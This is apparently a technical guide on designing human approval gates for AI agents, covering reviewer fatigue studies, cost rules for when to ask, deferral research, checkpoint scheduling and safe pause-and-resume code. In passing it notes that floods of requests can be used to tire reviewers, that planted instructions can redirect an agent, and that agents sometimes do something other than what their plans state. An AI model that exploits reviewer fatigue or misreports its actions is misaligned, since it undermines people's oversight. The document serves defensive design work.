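| What made it bad | The command was clearly dangerous | It broke a limit that the user had set | It went beyond the assigned task |

The biggest difference is the share of bad requests. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were bad, so a participant could soon learn to be suspicious. For an Anthropic tester who had already answered 50 requests, the dangerous one was at best one in 51, and it came after a long run in which approving had been the right answer. Hossain and colleagues warn that real deployments won't have an even split and call for studies that vary the proportion.

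Session length supports the same conclusion, since neither of the smaller studies lasted long enough for much fatigue to build up. The wording of the requests may also have helped reviewers. Yan's participants read that the agent wanted to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, which anyone can judge, while a command for a computer's operating system takes knowledge and effort to read. Anthropic's testers were professionals, though, and the company describes its commands as clearly dangerous. If difficulty were the main factor, we might expect the testers to have done better.

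The participants' main task may matter as much as their background. In the two smaller studies, participants mostly decided on requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were writing software and each request interrupted them. Li and colleagues' participants were also busy with something else, and few noticed a problem. One explained, "I was more focused on solving problems." Technical expertise didn't help. 6.8% of domain professionals who saw only the disclaimer noticed anything, compared with 9.6% of general users.

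Catch rates also vary greatly within a single study. Yan's participants all saw the same seven bad actions, in the same format, on the same simulated day. They blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling 79% of the time, but an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight only 12% of the time. That range is wider than the gap between Anthropic's result and Yan's. If Yan had included more harmless-looking actions like the phone call, the same reviewers would have had a lower overall catch rate.

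This is why the figures can't be pooled. The combined rate for all three studies, 339 rejections of 1,411 bad requests (24%), mostly reflects Anthropic hiring more people and doesn't describe any gate that anyone has built. We also can't tell how much each difference between the studies contributes, because nearly everything changed at once.

None of the three is a good forecast for the shop. An employee assigned to review refunds resembles the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues, because reviewing is the job. But the employee will also see hundreds of ordinary refunds for every fraudulent one, which is closer to what Anthropic's testers faced.

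### Habituation to repeated warnings

People pay less attention to something they have seen many times, even without deciding to stop reading it. Psychologists call this habituation. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling after that.

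The best evidence that this changes what people do comes from a 2018 field experiment by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They set up an app store and asked students to download and rank three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. They passed a quiz on the four permissions before starting, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

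At first, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of warning refused 55%, while those who saw warnings whose appearance kept changing still refused 76%. Attention also partly recovered after a day or more without warnings.

The decline occurred even though students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, compared with the dozens of requests that a coding agent can produce. Bad requests weren't rare, since more than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission. The task was also simple, because students only had to spot one of four phrases. The strongest sign of habituation is that changing the warnings' appearance helped, since a new colour or animation doesn't make an app more dangerous.

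Other experiments compressed the repetition into a single session. Vance and colleagues' review describes a 2013 experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box in rapid succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Anthropic swapped text in a similar way and got 13.6%, but the close match is probably a coincidence. In a follow-up to the 2013 experiment, showing the box more often cut the proportion who noticed immediately to a third.

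Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two of them in the field, in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. This could happen even if they knew the difference. So an employee at the shop might tune out refund requests after only a few if they look like notifications of a new email or software update.

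### Deciding that a request isn't worth reading

Some people skip a request because they judge that reading it isn't worth the time. With browser warnings, this may depend heavily on how often the warnings are right. Akhawe and Felt collected data on more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users in 2013. In the standard versions of the browsers, users clicked through between 7% and 23% of malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings that the browser couldn't verify a website's identity, which often appeared because the owner had set up the site badly.

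Most users therefore obeyed warnings that usually meant danger, but most Chrome users ignored warnings that were often false alarms. Firefox users clicked through only 33% of the identity warnings, perhaps partly because Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. The browsers differed in other ways too, so Akhawe and Felt treat fatigue as one of several possible causes.

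An approval request resembles the identity warning more than the malware warning. The browser showed malware warnings because it had found the site on a list of suspicious sites. A refund request appears because the amount is over a limit, and the reviewer knows that nearly all refunds over the limit are fine.

Reviewing requests can take more time than the benefit justifies. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision on a conventional request took 16.3 seconds. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who spends that long on each will read for about four and a half hours per bad request. At a catch rate of 45%, each catch takes about ten hours. That is worth it to stop an agent from deleting a company's customer records, but not to stop it from refunding a $62 kettle.

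In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had been doing well. One knew that checking so little was a bad habit and blamed a lack of discipline. The practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues also varied how closely they checked with the importance of the task, the time available and their trust in the agent. But Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may come from fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a settled preference.

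This explanation fits people who approve formatting changes without looking, but it fits Anthropic's result less well, because a sensible reviewer would want to stop a dangerous command. The reviewer has to read the request to find out that it is dangerous, though. After 50 harmless requests, it is reasonable to approve the next one without reading it, even though this occasionally means approving a dangerous command.

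### Rare problems and trust in the agent

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists have found this in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. When weapons are rare, searchers tend to stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

These two effects would change reviewers' decisions in different ways. If reviewers need stronger evidence, they will reject fewer bad requests and fewer harmless ones, and telling them to be more suspicious would raise both rates. If they stop looking too soon, they will miss the problem, and the same instruction would mostly make them reject more harmless requests. Knowing how many harmless requests Anthropic's testers rejected would also help tell the two effects apart, but Anthropic didn't report that number.

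Luggage screening is only a rough comparison, because a screener looks for a known kind of object. A reviewer at the shop may have to catch a refund going to the wrong one of two customers with the same surname, which requires checking the order rather than just scanning the screen.

Trust in the agent can have a similar effect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term automation bias for cases where reviewers trust automated output too much and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. They then have nothing to check the output against for errors. Such a reviewer may read the whole request and still approve it, assuming the agent had a good reason.

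Dissanayake and colleagues observed something like this in a controlled study of 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. Although the instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result (39%).

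They also often didn't realize they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. A reviewer's assurance that a request looked fine may therefore be less informative than a record of how long the reviewer spent on it, although part of the 10.8 minutes was spent making the repair.

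There were only six tasks, and four of them contained errors, so neither rare errors nor long repetition can explain these misses. Skill explains some of them. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants also had to find and repair faults in finished code, which is a different task from approving an action.

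The study weakly suggests that a single success may undo the caution that a failure produces. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, and across the whole study participants did no better after a visible failure than before one, so a larger study would need to confirm the pattern.

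### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true, but they have different remedies. Changing how requests look should reduce habituation but do little for a reviewer who has decided that reading isn't worth the time. Sending fewer harmless requests should help with both problems, and would also make bad requests a larger share of the rest. It might not help a reviewer who trusts the agent too much. That reviewer needs a way to check the request against something other than the agent's own account.

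The evidence is strongest for habituation, because Vance and colleagues randomly assigned people to different warnings and followed them for weeks. But they studied app permissions, and habituation within a session can't explain why Anthropic's testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session. An experiment on approval gates could separate the causes by randomly varying the number of earlier requests, the share of bad requests and the reviewer's main task. It would also need to record wrongful rejections, since a reviewer who has only become more suspicious will reject more legitimate requests as well as more bad ones.

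## Calculating when and how often to ask

Asking a reviewer to approve an action can prevent a loss, but it takes time and sometimes blocks a good action. A request is worth making when the expected benefit of preventing a loss outweighs the delay and the risk of blocking a good action.

### A rule for one action

If an action has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a wrong action would cause a loss of *L*, then running it without review has an expected loss of *p* × *L*.

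Asking a reviewer costs attention (*a*) and delay (*w*). The reviewer catches a wrong action with probability *q*, the catch rate, so an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* remains. If the action is good, the reviewer wrongly rejects it with probability *f*, and each such mistake costs *B*. The expected cost of asking is therefore

*a* + *w* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Asking is cheaper than running when this total is below *p* × *L*. Subtracting *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* from both sides gives the rule:

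**ask when *p* × *q* × *L* > *a* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B***

The left side is the loss that the reviewer can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the price of asking.

Suppose an agent pays suppliers. One payment in 500 is wrong (*p* = 0.2%), and a wrong payment loses $5,000. Each review costs $1 in attention and delay. The reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of good payments, and each wrong rejection costs $10 in extra work. Asking therefore costs $1 + 0.998 × 0.03 × $10, or about $1.30 per payment.

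Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 17%, asking about a payment prevents an expected loss of $1.70, which is more than the $1.30 it costs to ask. At 5%, it prevents only $0.50. The break-even catch rate is about 13%, so asking about the same payment can be worthwhile early in a session but wasteful later.

The $1 cost of asking is a guess, and the answer depends on it. A typical decision in the study by Hossain and colleagues took 16 seconds, which costs 16 cents at $36 an hour. The other 84 cents have to come from interrupting the reviewer's other work and from the delay, which grows if requests wait in a queue.

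### Running, asking and blocking

The idea of choosing between acting and asking by expected value goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program. LookOut read each email that a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

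Horvitz gave each outcome a value. Filling in a wanted appointment is best, and filling in an unwanted one is an annoyance. Asking falls in between, because it disrupts the user less than acting if the guess is wrong but wastes a moment if the guess is right. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives the expected value of each option. As the probability that the user wants a meeting rises, the best choice changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting. LookOut therefore needed only two threshold probabilities. These can change with the situation. For example, an unwanted appointment is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before acting.

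An approval gate needs a catch rate because a reviewer can approve a bad payment by mistake. Horvitz didn't need one for LookOut, whose users knew whether they wanted a meeting. Not acting is also an option for the gate, as it was for LookOut, but the rule above compares asking only with running the action.

In the supplier example, running every payment without review has an expected cost of $10.00 per payment. Blocking every payment costs $9.98, because 99.8% of them are good and each blocked good payment costs $10. Asking costs $9.60 at a 17% catch rate and $10.80 at 5%. So when the reviewer is tired and asking fails the test, blocking is the cheapest choice, but only two cents cheaper than running the payment.

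The difference matters more when the stakes are higher. If a wrong payment would lose $50,000, running the payment costs $100 on average, asking a reviewer who catches 5% of bad payments costs about $96, and blocking it costs $9.98. Under the rule, the agent should ask, even though blocking costs far less. Asking would beat blocking only if the reviewer caught more than 91% of bad payments.

With a $5,000 loss and the other figures unchanged, the best choice for each probability of error is as follows.

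| Catch rate | Run without asking | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 0.20% | Never | Above 0.20% |
| 17% | Below 0.15% | 0.15% to 0.21% | Above 0.21% |
| 60% | Below 0.04% | 0.04% to 0.43% | Above 0.43% |
| 90% | Below 0.03% | 0.03% to 1.7% | Above 1.7% |

A good reviewer is useful across a wide range of risks, but a poor one is useful only when running an action and blocking it would be almost equally harmful. A company that expects its reviewers to catch few bad actions should therefore use fixed rules to decide most actions.

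It may also be able to contain the action by reducing the possible loss. If the payment system capped each of the agent's payments at $500, the expected loss without review would fall to $1.00. That is less than the cost of asking, so review wouldn't be worthwhile even if the reviewer caught every mistake. Similarly, a mistake does less harm if the agent moves files to a folder where they stay for 30 days than if it deletes them outright.

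### Where the numbers come from

Many designers will choose a limit directly, as the shop did when it set $25 for refunds. Horvitz points out that such a threshold still implies costs and benefits. If a request costs $1 and the reviewer never makes a mistake, asking about $25 refunds is worthwhile only if at least one in 25 of them is wrong. If the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes, the share would have to be higher.

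That suggests the shop's limit is too low, unless one bad refund leads to others. A fraudster whose message works once may send it from a hundred accounts. If stopping the first refund would also stop the rest, *L* is the total the shop would lose before anyone noticed, perhaps $2,500. It would then be worth asking a perfect reviewer even if only one refund in 2,500 was the start of such a fraud.

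The probability of error is harder to estimate than the loss. The agent's model can estimate how likely it is to be right, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, found that such estimates are unreliable. They had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it passed cases on. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. With errors this large, the estimates can't distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.3% risk.

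The models also differed in how much risk they took, even within a family. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano tended not to act until its accuracy reached about 91%. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore get a very different number of approval requests without changing any rule.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju calculate that an agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. This is the rule above with a perfect reviewer. If a request costs $1 and an error costs $5,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.02%. If the reviewer catches only 17% of errors, the threshold rises to 0.15%, so an agent designed for a perfect reviewer will ask about many actions that don't justify a request.

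Training can teach a model to make this calculation. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model on worked examples, it chose correctly almost every time when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that information, it made up an accuracy figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic, so the hard part is finding a trustworthy value for *p*.

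A better source is the agent's own record. Someone can check a sample of past actions and count the bad ones, but rare errors need large samples. If an employee checks 1,500 payments and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.2%, the figure in the example. Past errors are also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who hasn't yet tried anything. A designer can allow for this uncertainty by calculating the answer for a low and a high value of *p*. If the answers match, a more precise estimate isn't needed.

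Sometimes a clarifying question would help more than an approval request. If the shop's agent doesn't know which of two orders a customer means, asking the customer makes a wrong refund less likely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats such questions as a case of "value of information", a theory it traces to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Under this theory, information is valuable only if it could change what the agent does next. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, used this principle to build a method that weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. In four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

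### When each request weakens the next

The rule treats requests separately, but each one may also leave the reviewer less attention for later ones. Suppose the supplier agent makes 50 identical requests in a session, and the catch rate falls in a straight line from 17% at the first request towards 5% after the fiftieth. The first request saves 40 cents more than it costs. The seventeenth gains about 2 cents, and every request after it loses money. Compared with never asking, asking about only the first 17 payments saves about $3.50, while asking about all 50 loses about $9.

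The straight line is an assumption, and fatigue may not be the cause of the drop that Anthropic measured. Still, the example shows how a gate can be useful at first and later become worse than having no gate, even though every request concerns the same risk.

Turan built a simulation in which too many requests also make a system less safe. A language model and a set of fixed rules gave each of Turan's 125 coding-agent actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after *l* requests was

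*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20% at request 65, where it stays.

Turan varied the threshold to find which share of actions the reviewer should see.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
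|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises and then falls as the share of actions under review increases. More review means fewer dangerous actions run automatically, but past some point the reviewer tires and lets dangerous ones through.

This shape depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and didn't measure. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant, sending more actions for review could never let more dangerous ones through. The choice of policy also depends heavily on this assumption. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 point for reviewing a safe action, 5 for running an action that needed approval, and 50 for running one that the gate should have blocked. If fatigue is ignored, sending almost everything for review gives the lowest total penalty. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio than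 50 to 1 would change that result.

The best shares, from 64% to 72%, also aren't targets for other gates. Turan deliberately chose difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous. In ordinary use, nearly all actions are harmless, so most requests would tire the reviewer without stopping a dangerous action, and the best share would probably be much lower. The simulated reviewer also starts out catching every dangerous action, which no group of real reviewers came close to doing in the studies of planted bad requests.

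A flood of requests can also be deliberate, if someone wants the reviewer to be tired or hurried when a harmful action arrives.

### Spending limited attention

If a reviewer can give only so many requests proper attention, the designer has to decide which ones deserve it. Researchers have studied this problem as "learning to defer", or training a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person.

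Most such systems assume that the person is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, decides who should take each case based on the case itself and the number of cases the person has already handled. The simulated experts become more accurate during a short warm-up, then less accurate along an S-shaped curve.

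Tracking fatigue helped most when the experts tired quickly. In a test of labelling everyday images, the researchers scored each system's accuracy from 0 to 100 across different divisions of the work. FALCON beat its best rival by 79.6 to 78.8 when the experts hardly tired, and by 72.4 to 67.4 when they tired quickly.

The researchers also tested FALCON with a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The rate among Anthropic's testers also fell by 12 percentage points, but that was more than two-thirds of their initial rate, compared with about a seventh for the radiologists. A designer therefore can't assume that a fatigue curve from one job applies to another.

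When the person is tired, FALCON lets the AI classify the image, an option that an approval gate often lacks. The equivalent for a gate would be to run the action without review, which is unsafe if the action could be a serious mistake. It is usually better to hold the request until the reviewer has rested, or to send it to someone else.

Other researchers set a fixed limit on each person's workload. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) studied a team that reviews possible bank fraud. Their method estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each case correctly, then assigns cases in batches without exceeding any analyst's daily capacity. In tests with nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

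The shop could use a simple version of this. If it has 200 refunds a day and an employee who can review 50 of them carefully, it can calculate *p* × *q* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* for each refund and send the 50 highest for review. These may not be the riskiest 50, because if the employee can't tell whether a suspicious refund is fraudulent, *q* is low and the review achieves little. Such a refund needs a rule or more evidence. The shop would also have to collect the day's refunds before ranking them, or predict what would arrive later.

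Ranking questions is harder when several agents are waiting for answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who can supply it. An agent can search for the answer, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Wang, Liu and Wang proved that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone is optimal, because the effect of answering one question first depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases, its average modelled cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules.

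In their model, an agent with other work to do can also be better off asking early, which can reduce *w* because the answer may arrive before the agent needs it. A gate for supplier payments could request approval as soon as the amount and recipient are final, while the agent prepares the rest of the paperwork.

A cap on the number of questions is simpler than any of these methods. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested caps on eight language models doing customer-service tasks with simulated users. They counted one unit of attention for every question, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, for instance because the user had already answered it. Allowing only one to three questions per task cut this total by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their uncapped task score. How often a model asked didn't predict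 how much its questions helped.

The caps applied only to clarifying questions, not to confirmations that the shop's or airline's policy required. Once an agent reached its cap, it carried on without asking. An approval gate can't safely do the same, because the action after the last permitted request would run without review. A gate with a cap should hold or block whatever comes next.

### Checking work partway through a long task

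An agent may take dozens of steps to edit a set of images or fill a shopping basket. Each step may be harmless and reversible, but an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The designer has to decide where to put confirmation points, which let the user check the work so far.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. Most participants checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem. They then corrected the faulty step and waited while the agent redid the work from there.

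The researchers turned this sequence into a model of the user's time. Suppose the user has verified the first *i* steps, and the next check comes after step *j*. If everything since the last check is right, the user only spends time confirming it. If step *m* was the first to go wrong, the user also has to find and correct it, wait for steps *m* to *j* again, and continue from step *m* − 1, the last one known to be right. The expected time is

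*T*(*i*, *j*) = *confirm* + *S*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*i*, *m*) × [*diagnose* + *correct* + *redo* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum covers every *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *S*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that all the steps from *i* + 1 to *j* are right, and *F*(*i*, *m*) is the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one. *V*(*i*) is the expected time still needed from step *i* if the user always checks at the best points. It is the smallest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checks, and it is zero once the user has verified the last step.

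Trying every possible schedule for a long task would take too much time, so Zhou and colleagues use dynamic programming. The program starts near the end of the task, where few choices remain, and works backwards. For each step, it stores the best place for the next check and reuses that answer when it works out earlier steps.

### Two steps by hand

Suppose a task has two steps, each step is right with probability 0.7, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The calculation leaves out correction time, which doesn't affect the choice because someone has to fix every error under either schedule.

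Start with the case where the user has verified step one. The only remaining check is after step two. It takes 1 unit, and there is a 0.3 chance of spending 2 more on diagnosis and redoing before facing the same situation again:

*V*(1) = 1 + 0.3 × (2 + *V*(1))

This gives *V*(1) = 1.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.29.

From the start, the user can wait until both steps are done. If step one is wrong, the user diagnoses one step and waits for two. If only step two is wrong, the user diagnoses two steps and waits for one. So

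*T*(0, 2) = 1 + 0.3 × (3 + *V*(0)) + 0.7 × 0.3 × (3 + *V*(1))

Checking after step one instead gives

*T*(0, 1) = 1 + 0.7 × *V*(1) + 0.3 × (2 + *V*(0))

*V*(0) is the smaller of the two. If that is the single check at the end, the first equation gives 4.30. Putting 4.30 into the second equation gives 4.49, which confirms that one check at the end is better.

With a less reliable agent, checking after step one becomes the better schedule. If each step is right with probability 0.5, *V*(1) is 4, and checking after step one takes 8.00 units, compared with 8.25 for waiting until the end. In general, waiting takes 1 − *p* − *p*² more units than checking after step one, where *p* now means the chance that a step is right, so the two schedules tie at an accuracy of about 62%.

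Longer tasks follow the same pattern. In a simulated 16-step task, the model puts a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% or fewer of the steps right. The number of checks falls quickly once accuracy passes 80%, and at 99% one check at the end is enough. If only a few steps in the middle are unreliable, the checks cluster around them. The model also spaces checks further apart when they take longer, and closer together when redoing work is slow.

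### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people supervising a simulated agent that made scripted mistakes. Each participant did a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end.

| | One check at the end | Checks during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to complete a task | 264.70 seconds | 228.86 seconds |
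| Participants who preferred it | 15% | 81% |

The extra checks reduced the average time by 13.54%. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for the cooking game and 7% for image editing. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each check took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

Checking along the way cut task time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but by only about 2% when the mistake came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task take 4.5% longer.

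The 13.54% saving is probably an overestimate for everyday use, because every task in the comparison contained a mistake. Even with the step accuracies the researchers assumed, 87.5% to 93%, the agent would complete about a third of tasks without a mistake, and extra checks on those tasks only take time. The saving would be smaller still with more reliable agents, and the model would schedule fewer checks for them. Participants also didn't try checking after every step, so the 81% preference shows only that most of them liked the schedule better than one check at the end.

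The model also assumes that a user who checks a faulty result always notices the fault. In the earlier observations, people missed or failed to locate an error in 5 of 40 trials. An error that gets past one check can be harder to find at the next, because the model and the user both treat everything before a passed check as correct.

### Why the schedule doesn't fit irreversible actions

In the model, the only harm from a mistake is the time it takes to find it and redo the work. That is reasonable for an image, because the agent can return to an earlier version. But if the shop's agent refunds the wrong customer at step three and the user checks after step five, running step three again doesn't bring the money back and may send a second payment.

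Adding the lost money to the cost of redoing the step would make the model check more often, but a check after the payment would still be too late. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can be irreversible, such as permanently deleting a file or emailing the wrong person. They suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

A designer can combine the two methods by placing an approval gate before each irreversible action and using the schedule for the reversible work in between. Suppose the shop's agent is handling 40 complaints about a faulty batch of kettles. It can match complaints to orders and calculate refunds with a scheduled check partway through, since correcting a spreadsheet takes only time. It then pauses for approval before sending the first refund, while the reviewer can still correct the whole list.

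### Approving a plan or approving each step

A reviewer who sees the plan can find a mistake before work begins. The user study suggests this is valuable, since early mistakes wasted the most time. Rejecting a good plan also does little harm, because the agent has nothing to undo.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. A reviewer could therefore spend up to 13 times as long on a plan as on a permission request and still make at least as many rejections per minute. Reviewing plans seems like a good use of time by this measure, but users also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the rejection rates don't measure how much harm each kind of rejection prevented.

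Approving a plan also can't replace approving its most dangerous steps. A plan to "refund customers affected by the faulty kettles" doesn't show that one refund will go to someone else with the same surname. The agent may also read a planted instruction after the user has approved the plan. And agents don't always do what they say they will. This was the most common error Zhou and colleagues saw in their first study, where one agent listed "click July 4th" but selected July 9th.

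A detailed plan can reduce the number of later requests if the software can check each call against it. If the reviewer approves a list of 40 order numbers, amounts and original cards, the gate can let exactly those refunds through and pause on anything else. The reviewer then reads one long request instead of 40 short ones, but still has to check each line as carefully as a separate request. If the plan only describes the goal, the gate can't check individual refunds against it, so each refund above the limit still needs its own approval.

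## Pausing a run and resuming it days later

When a refund needs approval, the shop's agent has to stop until a reviewer answers, which could take ten seconds or a few days. The simplest program would print the question, keep everything in memory and wait. That works when a developer is sitting at the keyboard, but not when a request arrives on Friday evening and the reviewer answers on Monday.

The waiting program loses its memory if it crashes or if the shop installs a new version. The connection can also fail during the wait. Caldeira (2026), in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, describes systems in which the tool's server holds a connection open while a person decides. Network equipment closes connections that stay quiet for too long, and the person's answer has to reach the same copy of the server that sent the question, which may have shut down by then. Each waiting run also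 takes up memory and a connection.

The alternative is to save the run, end the process, and let any process continue the run later. The saved state needs to include:

- the messages so far, including tool results, because the model has no other memory of the task
- the pending call, with its exact arguments and an ID
- any decisions that reviewers have already made
- the position in the program, including which steps have finished
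- the versions of the code, the agent's instructions and the tools

LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Temporal each do this differently, and each makes different mistakes easy.

### LangGraph reruns the interrupted step

LangGraph is a LangChain library for building an agent as a graph of functions, called nodes, that share a common state. A node requests approval by calling `interrupt()`.

1. `interrupt()` raises an exception, the mechanism that programs normally use to report errors. The node stops there, and control passes back to LangGraph.
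2. A component called a checkpointer saves the graph's state, usually in a database, under a thread ID that the application has chosen.
3. The application receives the question and shows it to a reviewer. The process can now end.
4. When the answer arrives, the application calls the graph again with the answer and the same thread ID. A new thread ID would start a new run with an empty state.
5. LangGraph runs the interrupted node again from its first line. This time, `interrupt()` returns the answer and the node continues.

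The rerun in step 5 can repeat a payment. Suppose a customer's kettle works but has a scratched lid, and the agent offers $10. The shop allows refunds up to $25 without review but requires approval for every email. A developer might put both actions in one node:

```python
def settle_complaint(state):
    refund(order=4417, amount=10)
    answer = interrupt({"email": state["draft"]})
    if answer["approved"]:
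        send_email(state["draft"])
```

The node issues a $10 refund on Monday, then pauses for a reviewer to approve the email. When the reviewer answers on Thursday, the node restarts from the beginning and refunds another $10, even if the reviewer rejects the email. The shop's monthly limit doesn't block the second refund because the two total only $20.

LangChain advises putting side effects after the interrupt or in a separate node. Here the refund should have its own node. LangGraph saves the state when that node finishes, so Thursday's answer reruns only the email node:

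```python
def give_refund(state):
    refund(order=4417, amount=10, key=state["refund_call_id"])

def answer_customer(state):
    answer = interrupt({"email": state["draft"]})
    if answer["approved"]:
        send_email(state["draft"])
```

The refund now also carries a key, because reordering alone doesn't prevent every duplicate payment. The process could crash after the payment service has sent the money but before LangGraph has recorded that the node finished. LangGraph would then run the node again, and without the key, the service would pay twice.

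An idempotency key makes such a retry safe. The payment company Stripe explains the mechanism in its documentation page *Idempotent requests*. The application sends a unique key with its request, and Stripe saves the result. If the same key arrives again, Stripe returns the saved result without repeating the payment, or returns an error if the parameters are different.

The application must create and save the key before the node runs, because a node that generates a random key would produce a different one on each rerun. The ID of the model's tool call works well. The order number alone would be too broad, because a second, justified $10 refund on the same order would return the first refund's result and pay the customer nothing.

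A key can't replace the reordering, because keys expire. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the first version of its interface keeps keys for at least 24 hours, and the same request can execute again after Stripe removes the key. The second version has a 30-day window. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* (2025) gives a default of 24 hours for a service that covers refunds. In the original single node, Thursday's rerun could therefore pay again even with a key from Monday. In the repaired version, a retry normally follows within minutes. If the outcome is still unknown after a day, Stripe advises checking what happened to the payment before retrying with either the old key or a new one.

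### Lost pauses and mismatched answers

Because LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, ordinary error handling can cancel the pause. Programmers often wrap unreliable code in a block that catches exceptions, so that one failed lookup doesn't crash the program. If `interrupt()` is inside a block that catches everything, the question never reaches LangGraph and the node keeps running. If the next line sends the refund, it goes out without approval. The developer should keep `interrupt()` out of such blocks, or catch only specific errors, and test that the run stops.

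A node with several interrupts has another weakness. LangGraph keeps a list of answers and matches them to the interrupts by position, so the first interrupt gets the first answer. Suppose one node asks about a $62 refund and then about the email before it acts.

1. On Monday the reviewer approves the refund. The node reruns and pauses at the email.
2. On Tuesday the shop raises its limit to $75, so the code no longer asks about a $62 refund.
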